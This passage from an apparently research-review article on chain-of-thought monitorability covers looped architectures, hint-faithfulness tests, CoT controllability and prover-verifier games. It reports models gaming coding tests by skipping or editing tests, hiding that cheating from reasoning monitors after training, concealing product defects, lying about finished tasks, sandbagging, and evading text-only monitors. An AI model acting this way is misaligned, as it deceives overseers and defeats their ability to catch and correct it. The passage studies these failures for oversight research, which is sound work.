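2. The vector passes through layers 1 to 22.
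3. The model doesn't choose a token yet, but sends the resulting vector back to layer 1.
4. The vector passes through the same 22 layers again, with the same weights.
5. The model chooses the next token.

It therefore passes each token through 44 layers while storing the weights of only 22. This saves memory, but each token takes about as much computation as in an ordinary 44-layer model.

In the earlier treasure hunt, a 60-layer model could follow 60 clues before it had to write down its progress. With two passes through its layers, it could follow 120. A fixed number of extra passes raises the limit, as adding layers would, but doesn't remove it.

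The limit means much less if the number of passes can change. Raschka describes a 2025 model with two opening layers, four layers that repeat and two closing layers. Whoever runs it chooses the number of passes, so

depth = 2 + 4 × passes + 2

Eight passes give the model a depth of 36 layers, and 64 passes give it 260. The weights are the same in both cases, so a safety test run at eight passes could poorly predict how the model behaves at 64. Performance on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight passes, but mathematics and programming benefited from more.

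Passing vectors from one token to the next, as in neuralese, removes the fixed limit. *Full-bandwidth transformer*, a paper from August 2026 that Raschka summarises, tried a version of this with a billion-parameter model. The model wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions.

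Looping seems to help with the kind of work that overseers would like to see in text. In another set of experiments that Raschka describes, reusing layers barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. Looping also saves money on training. *SMELT* (2026) estimates that a looped model needs about 7% to 18% less training computation to predict text as well as an ordinary model that is of comparable size and costs about the same to run. That saving is modest but large enough for a company to want.

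### The argument over Astra's design

About two days before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. The report alarmed safety researchers, as described earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change.

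Pachocki replied with the statement mentioned earlier, that the computation depth of OpenAI's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

If Pachocki's figure is right, it rules out the most worrying designs, in which Astra would do most of its thinking in long chains of vectors. Doubling Gemma 3's opaque serial depth would give only about 23,000 steps, whereas passing its vectors forward a hundred times would give more than a million. The figure is still consistent with a second pass through the layers. Raschka notes that twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the figure, though he thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping.

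The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unhelpful because the jump in silent reasoning came between Sol and Astra. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, Pachocki's statement would still be true, even though Astra would be four times as deep as its predecessor, Sol.

Raschka doubts that looping had much to do with Astra's shorter reasoning. More capable models tend to make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need fewer tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and he doesn't think this makes Sol much less interpretable. This is a good explanation for short chains of thought but a weaker one for an eightfold rise in a time horizon, which measures what a model can do with no chain of thought.

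OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but the system card doesn't rule them out as a cause of the rise in no-CoT ability. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Korbak went further and attributed the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, rather than to architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning.

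### OpenAI's November study

The November 2026 study in which OpenAI linked reinforcement learning and model-generated data to greater CoT controllability also examined no-CoT capability, as a second proxy for monitorability. Pachocki was among the researchers, as was Korbak, who had left OpenAI by then. They found that some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. So did lower perplexity, which means better predictions of text by the base model:

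perplexity = 2^(average surprise per token, in bits)

A model with an average surprise of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

As models get better at predicting text, they plausibly also get better at reasoning silently, because people often leave out their working when they write. If a textbook gives a problem and then prints the answer on the next line, a model that hasn't memorised the answer can predict it only by working it out before the next token.

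draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity reliably do better without written reasoning after further training. If this relationship is causal, it will be hard to avoid, because lower perplexity is what pre-training is for. OpenAI itself concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

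The findings on reinforcement learning are less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models became worse at controlling their chains of thought with additional reinforcement learning. The November study found that reinforcement learning can improve control, and Astra's control rose notably during that training. The effect may therefore depend on the model, or on a training detail that OpenAI hasn't publicly identified.

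Both proxies measure what a model can do rather than what it usually does. A model with a long no-CoT horizon may still explain itself fully, and one that can leave something out when told to may never do so unprompted. The proxies can also miss failures. A model might need a long chain of thought, have little control over it, and still not mention that a patient's opinion swayed its diagnosis. With Astra, both proxies rose as monitorability fell under ordinary conditions. This gives some support for using them, but it comes from only one comparison between two models.

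### Capability or architecture?

Capability and architecture are hard to separate as causes of better silent reasoning. If looping lowers a model's perplexity for the same amount of computing power, a company could add loops, see silent reasoning improve, and truthfully say that the improvement matched the model's greater capability. It would be more useful to know whether a looped model does more silent reasoning than an ordinary model with the same perplexity.

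General capability probably explains most of the long-run growth. If the horizon doubled every year up to GPT-5.5, it was about 20 seconds when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. Astra's probable horizon is roughly 40 to 110 times as long, while its depth has at most doubled. Depth could explain that growth only if a small increase had a very large effect.

The latest jump is harder to explain this way. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that Astra's general capability should have given it a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes on the AI Security Institute's test. If the 30.9-minute figure is correct, something else multiplied the horizon by between three and six. Looping is a plausible cause, because Astra made some of its largest gains on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as chains of lookups. But Astra improved much less on Sudoku, which also needs many sequential steps. Contamination could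 explain part of the jump, as could training that favoured short reasoning, if it gave the model practice at skipping steps. The evidence doesn't yet strongly favour any of these explanations. The cause matters for proposals to set an industry limit on depth, because such a limit would do little about silent reasoning that comes from better prediction.

The easiest check would be to retest Astra on mathematics problems written after its training ended. If its no-CoT horizon fell to between 5 and 9 minutes, no architectural explanation would be needed. If it stayed near 30, OpenAI could plot perplexity against no-CoT horizon for several generations of its models, which draganover wants every leading company to publish. Lower perplexity would be enough to explain Astra's result if it fell on the line through the earlier models, but if it sat well above that line, something else must have helped.

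Researchers could then test looping directly by training two models on the same data to the same perplexity, one with loops and one without, and comparing their horizons. They could also vary the number of passes in a model built to allow it, which would change the depth but not the weights or training data. A third test would compare saved versions of Astra from different points in its reinforcement learning. They all have the same architecture, so if the horizon rose sharply from one version to the next, a change in architecture couldn't be the whole explanation.

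## Does readable reasoning stay truthful under training?

A chain of thought can be written in perfect English and still leave out whatever decided the answer. Overseers may find this harder to deal with than garbled text, where they can at least tell that they are missing something. Training a model to write clearly could make its reasoning easier to read but no more truthful.

### Planting a hint

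Researchers can't look up the real reason for a model's answer, so they supply one by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, like the planted cues described earlier. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint is probably the reason, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought admits it:

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning admits the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

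*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who added biases to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. Models followed these cues but didn't mention them when explaining their answers.

Those models came before reasoning training. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a person's suggested answer, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata and improperly obtained information. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

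"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" reports that outcome-based reinforcement learning at first made models' written reasoning somewhat more faithful to what influenced their answers, but the improvement levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its written reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time in most test environments.

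In Young's tests, 12 open-weight models admitted the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is bad for oversight because a leaked answer key is a helpful hint, so an agent that finds one might not disclose it.

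Reading the reasoning is still much better than reading only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that reading only the answer misses more than half of the cases in which a misleading hint took effect. The gap between reasoning and answer varies a lot by model. Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged the hint in its reasoning or its answer, but not both, in 94.7% of cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

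### Incomplete or untruthful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as untruthful. A model combines many influences, and no short text could list them all. Similarly, someone who says they took a job for the salary may not be lying if they leave out that they also liked the office.

To test this, they had small models answer the same hinted question many times and measured how often at least one chain of thought mentioned the hint. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, that rate reached almost 90% within 16 attempts for one model. They take this as a sign that the model had often left the hint out for brevity. Extra attempts hardly raised the rate when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares.

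The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains would get there too:

chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts = 1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 ≈ 0.89

A monitor usually has only the one chain the model wrote before it acted. In this example, that chain would leave out the hint 87% of the time.

Their other evidence is stronger. They took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those chains had helped produce the answer even though they didn't mention the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes finding where a hint acts by rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning and seeing where the answers start to shift. A gradual shift would suggest that the hint had slightly biased many steps, each of which might look reasonable by itself.

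These findings are a good reason not to call every omission a lie. But an explanation that leaves out what a monitor is checking for is no more useful for monitoring than a false one.

### Punishing incriminating thoughts

In March 2025, OpenAI published the best-known experiment on the effects of training a model to have clean-looking reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, first showed how useful the reasoning was for catching cheating when training had not graded it. GPT-4o monitored a stronger frontier reasoning model while that model trained on coding tasks. The stronger model had found two tricks that worked in almost every environment: exiting the program before all the tests had run, and making the tests skip. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it could read the reasoning as well as the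 actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions.

A developer with a monitor that good will want to use it in training. The researchers tried this on a less advanced model, in coding environments where it could cheat by editing the tests. They had told the model not to, and they could detect cheating without the monitor by undoing the edits and rerunning the original tests. When they rewarded the model only for passing, it often cheated and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so, and a monitor that read only this reasoning caught almost every case. They then rewarded the model only if it passed without setting off the monitor.

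The model cheated less after this change and produced more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of the cheating. The model's reasoning looked like ordinary work on the problem.

This could be a bad trade. As a made-up example, suppose a model cheats on 60% of tasks and a monitor catches 95% of the cheating, so 3% of tasks involve undetected cheating. If training halves the cheating to 30% but the monitor catches only 2% of what remains, undetected cheating rises to about 29% of tasks. The developer would see far fewer alarms and might think the problem was nearly solved.

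OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which announced the work, says of penalising models' bad thoughts that "it makes them hide their intent". The paper is a little more favourable to the practice, reporting that early in training the penalty gave a more capable model that cheated no more than before. A developer could in principle stop at that point, but would need to know when the hiding began. Baker and colleagues knew because they could check for cheating without the monitor, but a company training a model on thousands of kinds of task often can't.

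Baker and colleagues also tried leaving the reasoning alone and using the monitor as a filter, so that the model had to try again whenever the monitor flagged an attempt. This doesn't teach the model to hide anything, but it can take a lot of compute, because midway through training the model often failed to produce anything acceptable in 32 tries. They call the tradeoff needed to keep reasoning monitorable a "monitorability tax" and recommend that developers consider accepting it.

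The cheating in the second experiment was crude, and a monitor that could also see the edited tests would have caught it much more easily. More complicated cheating might require the model to reason about it in writing. Even so, the experiment shows that a chain of thought can become misleading without becoming harder to read.

### Grading only the output

OpenAI advised grading what a model does, but not its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., ICLR 2026) shows two ways in which training against a monitor that sees only outputs can still lead a model to hide bad behaviour from anyone who reads its reasoning.

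One way training could make readable reasoning less truthful is through generalisation. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe as well.

The other route comes from the order of the text. The model writes its reasoning first, and the reasoning influences the output. Suppose that a model writes sales emails, and a grader who sees only the emails rejects any that look manipulative. Half the time the model plans openly to frighten the customer, and 50% of the resulting emails pass. The other half of the time it writes a harmless-looking plan, and 80% pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass, the average reward is 0.65, so the average advantages are

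open plan: 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15

harmless-looking plan: 0.80 − 0.65 = +0.15

Training therefore makes harmless-looking plans more common, even though the grader never read them. This is what the developer wanted if those plans lead to honest emails, but it is a problem if the emails only look honest, because the model then becomes less likely to state in its plans what it is doing.

Drori and colleagues introduced two mitigations for these problems that improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training. So developers may be able to avoid some of this damage without giving up capability. But the pressure comes from grading outputs, and developers can't stop doing that because every company has to train its models to give acceptable answers.

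Related experiments suggest that training can make reasoning less truthful in even less direct ways. Bakker and Anwar cite work by Haskins and colleagues, who trained a customer-support model on documents that taught it to conceal product defects. They also trained it on documents stating that a monitor read its reasoning and that developers might shut it down if they caught it. The model learned to keep denying defects while making its strategy harder to see. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and nobody had graded the model's reasoning.

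Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment. The model trained with a common penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour learned to cheat with reasoning that didn't match what it did. The model trained without the penalty also cheated, but its reasoning stayed faithful. This may be because the original model would rarely have written "I will now cheat", so the penalty discouraged the model from describing its cheating honestly. One pair of runs is weak evidence, but if the result holds up it would be awkward, because the same penalty probably helps to keep reasoning in readable English.

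### When companies graded the reasoning by accident

Some developers have graded the chain of thought without meaning to. OpenAI built a system to detect this in its training runs and found that some of the AI graders used to train recent models could read the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, an affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. At Anthropic, a similar mistake exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

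Outsiders had little chance of noticing. An earlier Redwood Research post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such pressure on its models' reasoning.

OpenAI concluded that its mistake had probably done little harm, mainly because letting the graders see the reasoning had made no easily measurable difference to their scores, and the models' monitorability score had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the monitorability score, but it didn't rerun it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

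Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Part of the remaining concern comes from the size of the training runs. OpenAI's comparison of graders couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning had changed 1% of the affected scores. If the whole run came to ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, the amount of text involved could be as high as

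10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

According to the review, this is plausibly more reinforcement learning than was used in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability. OpenAI's own experiments found no substantial change in properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, even though most of them applied the pressure to more samples than its released models had received. But rare, alarming thoughts might disappear from a model's written reasoning much sooner than its tone changed.

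The review gives an example of what the tests could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. The model might learn not to mention the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score wouldn't change. The reviewer thought it unlikely that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind, putting the chance at perhaps 3%. If it had, a monitor would probably still notice the model reasoning about a harmful action, but developers would have lost an early sign that the model had goals they didn't want.

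This seems a fair assessment, though it depends on trusting OpenAI. The reviewer says the public evidence wouldn't convince a reader who assumed the company had reported selectively. He also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because pressure that spreads from outputs, or training on text from earlier models, could plausibly do more damage.

### Can ordinary training make reasoning more truthful?

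Some evidence suggests that training can instead make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju trained two small models with rewards only for accuracy and format, and monitors often became better at detecting the influence of planted hints.

The improvement depended heavily on the training data and was largest when the data included instruction-following tasks, in which the model must satisfy explicit constraints. With a mixture of all the data, g-mean² (the monitoring score that combines detections and false alarms) rose by up to 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500. With mathematics alone, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. Training one of the models on science questions made it harder to monitor on code and on tests of deliberate underperformance.

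Problem difficulty and response length also mattered. One model's monitoring score averaged 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Doubling the maximum response length during training, from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29. Frontier developers train on hard problems and allow very long responses, so they may get less of this benefit than the main result suggests.

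It is also unclear how much of the gain is truthfulness. Models with better scores paid more attention to the prompt and tended to pay less attention to their reasoning when answering. Since the hint is in the prompt, a model could get better at mentioning it without relying more on its written reasoning. The paper warns of "a false sense of monitorability" for this reason. To check, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and looked at whether the final answer also changed. The results mostly agreed with the monitoring scores for the larger model, which suggests that much of its improvement was real, but the agreement was less consistent for the smaller one.

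The results show that outcome-based training does not always make reasoning less truthful. They fit the early improvement Anthropic saw in 2025, which also levelled off.

### Can a model choose what its reasoning reveals?

The pressures described so far can make reasoning misleading even if a model cannot deliberately control its reasoning. CoT controllability measures how well it can. Researchers give a model a problem and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to avoid a certain word or write only in lower case, and count how often it complies. These instructions are harmless, but a model that can keep a word out of its reasoning on request might also be able to avoid mentioning a plan.

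OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results in March 2026. It tested how often 13 models followed instructions about their chains of thought, and no current frontier model scored above 15.4%. The Decoder reported that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 36.1%, and that the models followed such instructions 37.8% to 69.3% of the time in their final answers. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, noticed its mistake, and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

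There were already reasons for caution. In research published by METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) pointed out that the controllability score had risen from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. He also found that training four open-weight models on just 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions raised their average score from 2.9% to 8.8% on a different set of instructions. That average is still low, but the increase suggests that developers could raise controllability by accident.

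Six months after the reassuring result, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on controlling its chain of thought. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one test, Astra was instructed to think about anything except the question. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and it then gave the right answer. Astra's control increased especially during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating the causes when it released the model.

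A high controllability score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's reasoning is less truthful. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models. On a test of whether a monitor could follow the steps of a physics solution, models that were better at adding text or changing its style were easier to monitor, while those better at leaving things out were harder to monitor. Other tests showed weaker or mixed patterns, and 12 models are too few to be conclusive, but it makes sense to report the ability to leave things out as a separate score. This distinction gives little reason to dismiss Astra's score, because OpenAI found the increase across all eight types of instruction, including avoiding keywords.

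In adversarial tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors that read only its text, though OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in its reasoning. Most of these tests included instructions to evade monitoring, and Astra may rarely do so unprompted. Other companies' models may also be able to hide reasoning that they usually write out. Bakker and Anwar cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to.

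Less truthful reasoning can also make it harder to tell how a model behaves. OpenAI reran about 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and used an AI monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, which OpenAI counts as evidence that Astra is better aligned. But the number of flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught half as much of it. Weaker monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many serious cases, such as deleting data without permission, are visible in a model's actions, and Astra did better on other alignment tests. Still, when a model has also become harder to monitor, a fall in flags doesn't by itself show that it behaves better.

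### How to tell whether a readable chain is truthful

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is truthful about a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating, though no single test can show that it is truthful about everything. Baker and colleagues suggest treating the reasoning as faithful about a property if it contains all the information needed to predict it. If some monitor can accurately predict cheating from the reasoning, the information must be there. If every monitor fails, the information may be missing, or the monitors may be unable to extract it.

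Bakker and Anwar test separately whether the reasoning affects the output and whether the output matches the reasoning. For the first, they cut the chain short and measure how the likely outcomes change. For the second, they have an AI judge compare the reasoning with the output. Both checks are necessary. One of their models often described a general solution to a coding problem and then wrote a program that worked only on the known tests. Such reasoning can be clear and sensible throughout and still not match the program.

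After training against a monitor, a model cheated on 86.3% of its coding tasks, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. An extra training stage reduced cheating to 26.6% of tasks, and the monitor then caught 37.4% of it, with few additional false alarms. The model's reasoning also matched its programs more often. When training rewarded longer reasoning instead, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating, so extra length wasn't enough to make the reasoning informative. The extra stage cut undetected cheating from about 85% of tasks to about 17%, a large improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

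The hardest thing to test is whether training has removed rare admissions like the ones in Redwood Research's example. Researchers could give a model an unwanted goal on purpose, confirm that it acts on the goal, and measure how often its reasoning mentions it. They could then train one copy with a grader that sometimes sees the reasoning and another with a grader that never does. If the model originally mentioned the goal in one chain out of 1,000, the chance of finding no mention in 3,000 chains would be

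0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

A few thousand chains from each copy would therefore be enough to detect whether mentions of the goal had disappeared completely, though detecting a partial decline would take many more. The researchers would also have to check whether each copy still pursues the goal. If the mentions disappear because the model has dropped the goal, the training has worked. If the copy whose grader saw the reasoning still pursues the goal but no longer mentions it, the grading has made its reasoning less truthful.

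## Can weaker overseers follow stronger models?

A chain of thought can be readable and truthful and still be too hard for its overseer to check. A first-year law student could read every word of a tax specialist's notes and miss the step that breaks the law. AI monitors are often in the student's position. Developers want monitors cheap enough to run on everything, and they have nothing stronger than their newest model to check it with. (They could use another copy of the same model, but a copy might make the same mistakes or cover for the original.)

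A weaker model can monitor a stronger one well, as GPT-4o did when it caught a stronger model cheating on coding tasks. Whether this will hold over several generations of models is less clear. If each new model is harder to follow than the last and monitors improve more slowly, oversight will get worse even if the models still write their reasoning in plain English.

### OpenAI's three types of test

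OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) measures how well monitors perform and what affects this. It has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, grouped into three types by how the researchers know what the monitor should find.

In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt and ask the monitor whether the change affected the model's behaviour. A simple version is to plant a hint in the prompt. OpenAI added more natural changes, such as presenting a story about a quarrel as either the user's own or a stranger's, to see whether the model sides with the user.

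Process tests use problems that have only a few known solution methods. In one, a muon (a short-lived particle) travels 1,000 metres in its average lifetime of two millionths of a second, and the model has to find its speed. Simple division gives an answer faster than light, so the model has to use relativity. Experts listed three ways to solve the problem. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor should find it in the chain of thought. These tests measure only detection, because a wrong answer doesn't show that the model used none of the methods. It may have used one and made an arithmetic mistake.

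Outcome-property tests rely on a fact that researchers can establish from the model's actions. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes the task's tests, the model must have cheated. In another outcome-property test, all of the model's tools fail, and the monitor has to notice if the model lies about having finished.

GPT-5 Thinking was a much better monitor when it saw only the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and final answer, and monitors generally did best when they saw all three. Longer chains were usually easier to monitor. The researchers also checked the outcome-property tests for misbehaviour that the monitor had missed. They found real misses in the broken-tools test, probably because a model doesn't need to reason to say that it finished a job. In the other outcome-property tests, they found only cases that seemed wrongly labelled.

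All the monitors were OpenAI models. OpenAI's models mostly scored higher than the outside models in the comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that the monitor may have been more familiar with how OpenAI models write. A monitor from another company might do worse on the same text.

### Paying for better monitoring

The most relevant result for weaker overseers is that a weak monitor usually judged a strong model's behaviour better when the researchers gave it more computing power to think for longer. Access to the chain of thought improved the monitor's initial performance and increased its gain from the extra time. This is plausible, because a monitor that sees only a few commands soon runs out of things to check.

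A developer can also make monitoring easier by changing the model that does the work. If a large model at low reasoning effort and a smaller one at high effort solve the same share of tasks, the smaller model is easier to monitor because it writes more. But its long chains of thought also make it more expensive to run, which is another form of the monitorability tax. The swap works best when the large model runs at low effort, since a smaller model usually can't match a larger one running at full effort.

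The follow-up questions described earlier also helped the monitor, and in many environments they helped substantially. They work like the law student asking the specialist to explain a step. OpenAI calls this finding preliminary, and a model that misled the monitor once could mislead it again in its answers.

The researchers followed two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and an early version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a notable dip midway through the Codex Max run. It largely rose and fell with the length of the chains of thought.

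One test seemed to show that sandbagging became harder to detect late in training. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later traced this apparent change to noise. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the test was scoring the monitor on wrong answers that looked deliberate by chance. The corrected method uses some samples to identify questions where the intervention has a real effect and separate samples to score the monitor. After the correction, too few questions remained late in the run to report a score. This problem will be more common with better-behaved models, because they give researchers less misbehaviour to test monitors on.

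### Which conclusions still hold?

The 2025 researchers saw no particular reason to worry about the trends they had measured. For a while, newer models provided little evidence against that view. thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, a blog commentary on OpenAI's documentation for that model, describes the model's monitorability as mostly similar to that of earlier models.

GPT-6 Astra was an exception to this pattern. It was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and longer reasoning closed only part of the gap, which casts some doubt on the advice to make models reason for longer.

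The reassuring result about reinforcement learning also looks weaker now that OpenAI has linked such training to models having more control over their chains of thought. The finding about monitors' computing power needs to be repeated on Astra, because a short chain of thought gives a monitor less to examine with its extra computing power. Using a smaller model may still work best, since it doesn't require Astra's reasoning to be easy to follow, but a company couldn't use its best model for that work.

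The original comparison between reading a model's actions and reading its chain of thought still matters for hard tasks. OpenAI says Astra appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex work.

### Can a weaker model use a stronger one's reasoning?

A monitor might recognise a suspicious phrase without understanding the argument around it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested understanding more directly. They gave a weak model the opening part of a stronger model's chain of thought and had it finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer excerpts and averaged the results:

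transfer utility = weak model's average accuracy across all excerpt lengths

Suppose a weak model solves 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of problems after reading a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of a stronger model's reasoning. The transfer utility is the average of these figures, 60%. If another model's reasoning skips steps, the figures might be 10%, 10%, 20% and 80%, which average 30%. The weak model solves most problems after reading either model's full reasoning, but it solves far fewer after reading only part of the second model's.

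The researchers collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open-weight models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The main weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39), and chain length didn't explain this pattern.

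This is weaker evidence of a general decline than it sounds. The paper's overall rankings of the 12 models by accuracy and by transfer utility have a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th for transfer utility, but Kimi K2 Thinking was third for accuracy and first for transfer utility. Some strong models write reasoning that weak ones can use, so being good at the problems doesn't inevitably make a model's reasoning hard to follow.

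Transfer utility also helped to predict how well weak monitors could check whether a solution was correct. On mathematics problems that most of the 12 models got wrong, the differences were large:

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Its overall accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Monitor's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 0.63 |
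| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 0.47 |

(F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors the monitor catches with the share of its flags that are right.)

On the logic puzzles, more useful reasoning led to fewer false alarms but didn't help the monitor catch more errors. On the science questions, transfer utility had no predictive value after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. They think the weak monitors didn't know enough science. Clear reasoning doesn't help a reader check a fact, such as a boiling point, that they don't already know.

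Guan and colleagues point out that a model doing long multiplication can leave out the fact that two times two is four, because any monitor can fill it in. A weaker monitor can fill in less, so the model would have to spell out more as the gap in knowledge between them grows, but outcome-based training doesn't reward it for doing so. Having AI grade the reasoning might not help either, since the scores from three reward models were almost unrelated to the reasoning's transfer utility.

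The weak readers in this study were tiny, and companies use far more capable monitors. The researchers also found only correlations, so training a model to write more useful reasoning might not make it easier to monitor.

### Prover-verifier games

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with primary-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained model.

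Their alternative was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the prover's earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince it.

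In each round, the verifier trains on the tricks that worked in the previous one. It gradually became harder to fool, and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for people to check. These people had taken no part in the training, so it is encouraging that making solutions clearer to a small model also made them clearer to people.

The prover's accuracy improved about half as much as it would have with training for correct answers alone. If ordinary training raised a model's accuracy from 40% to 80%, for example, this method would raise it to about 60%. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax. It is much larger than the slight loss DeepSeek accepted to keep its model's reasoning in one language, but checkable solutions also help an overseer much more than single-language reasoning does.

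The training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pre-training compute. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both failures, but their results suggest that developers will need larger verifiers as provers grow.

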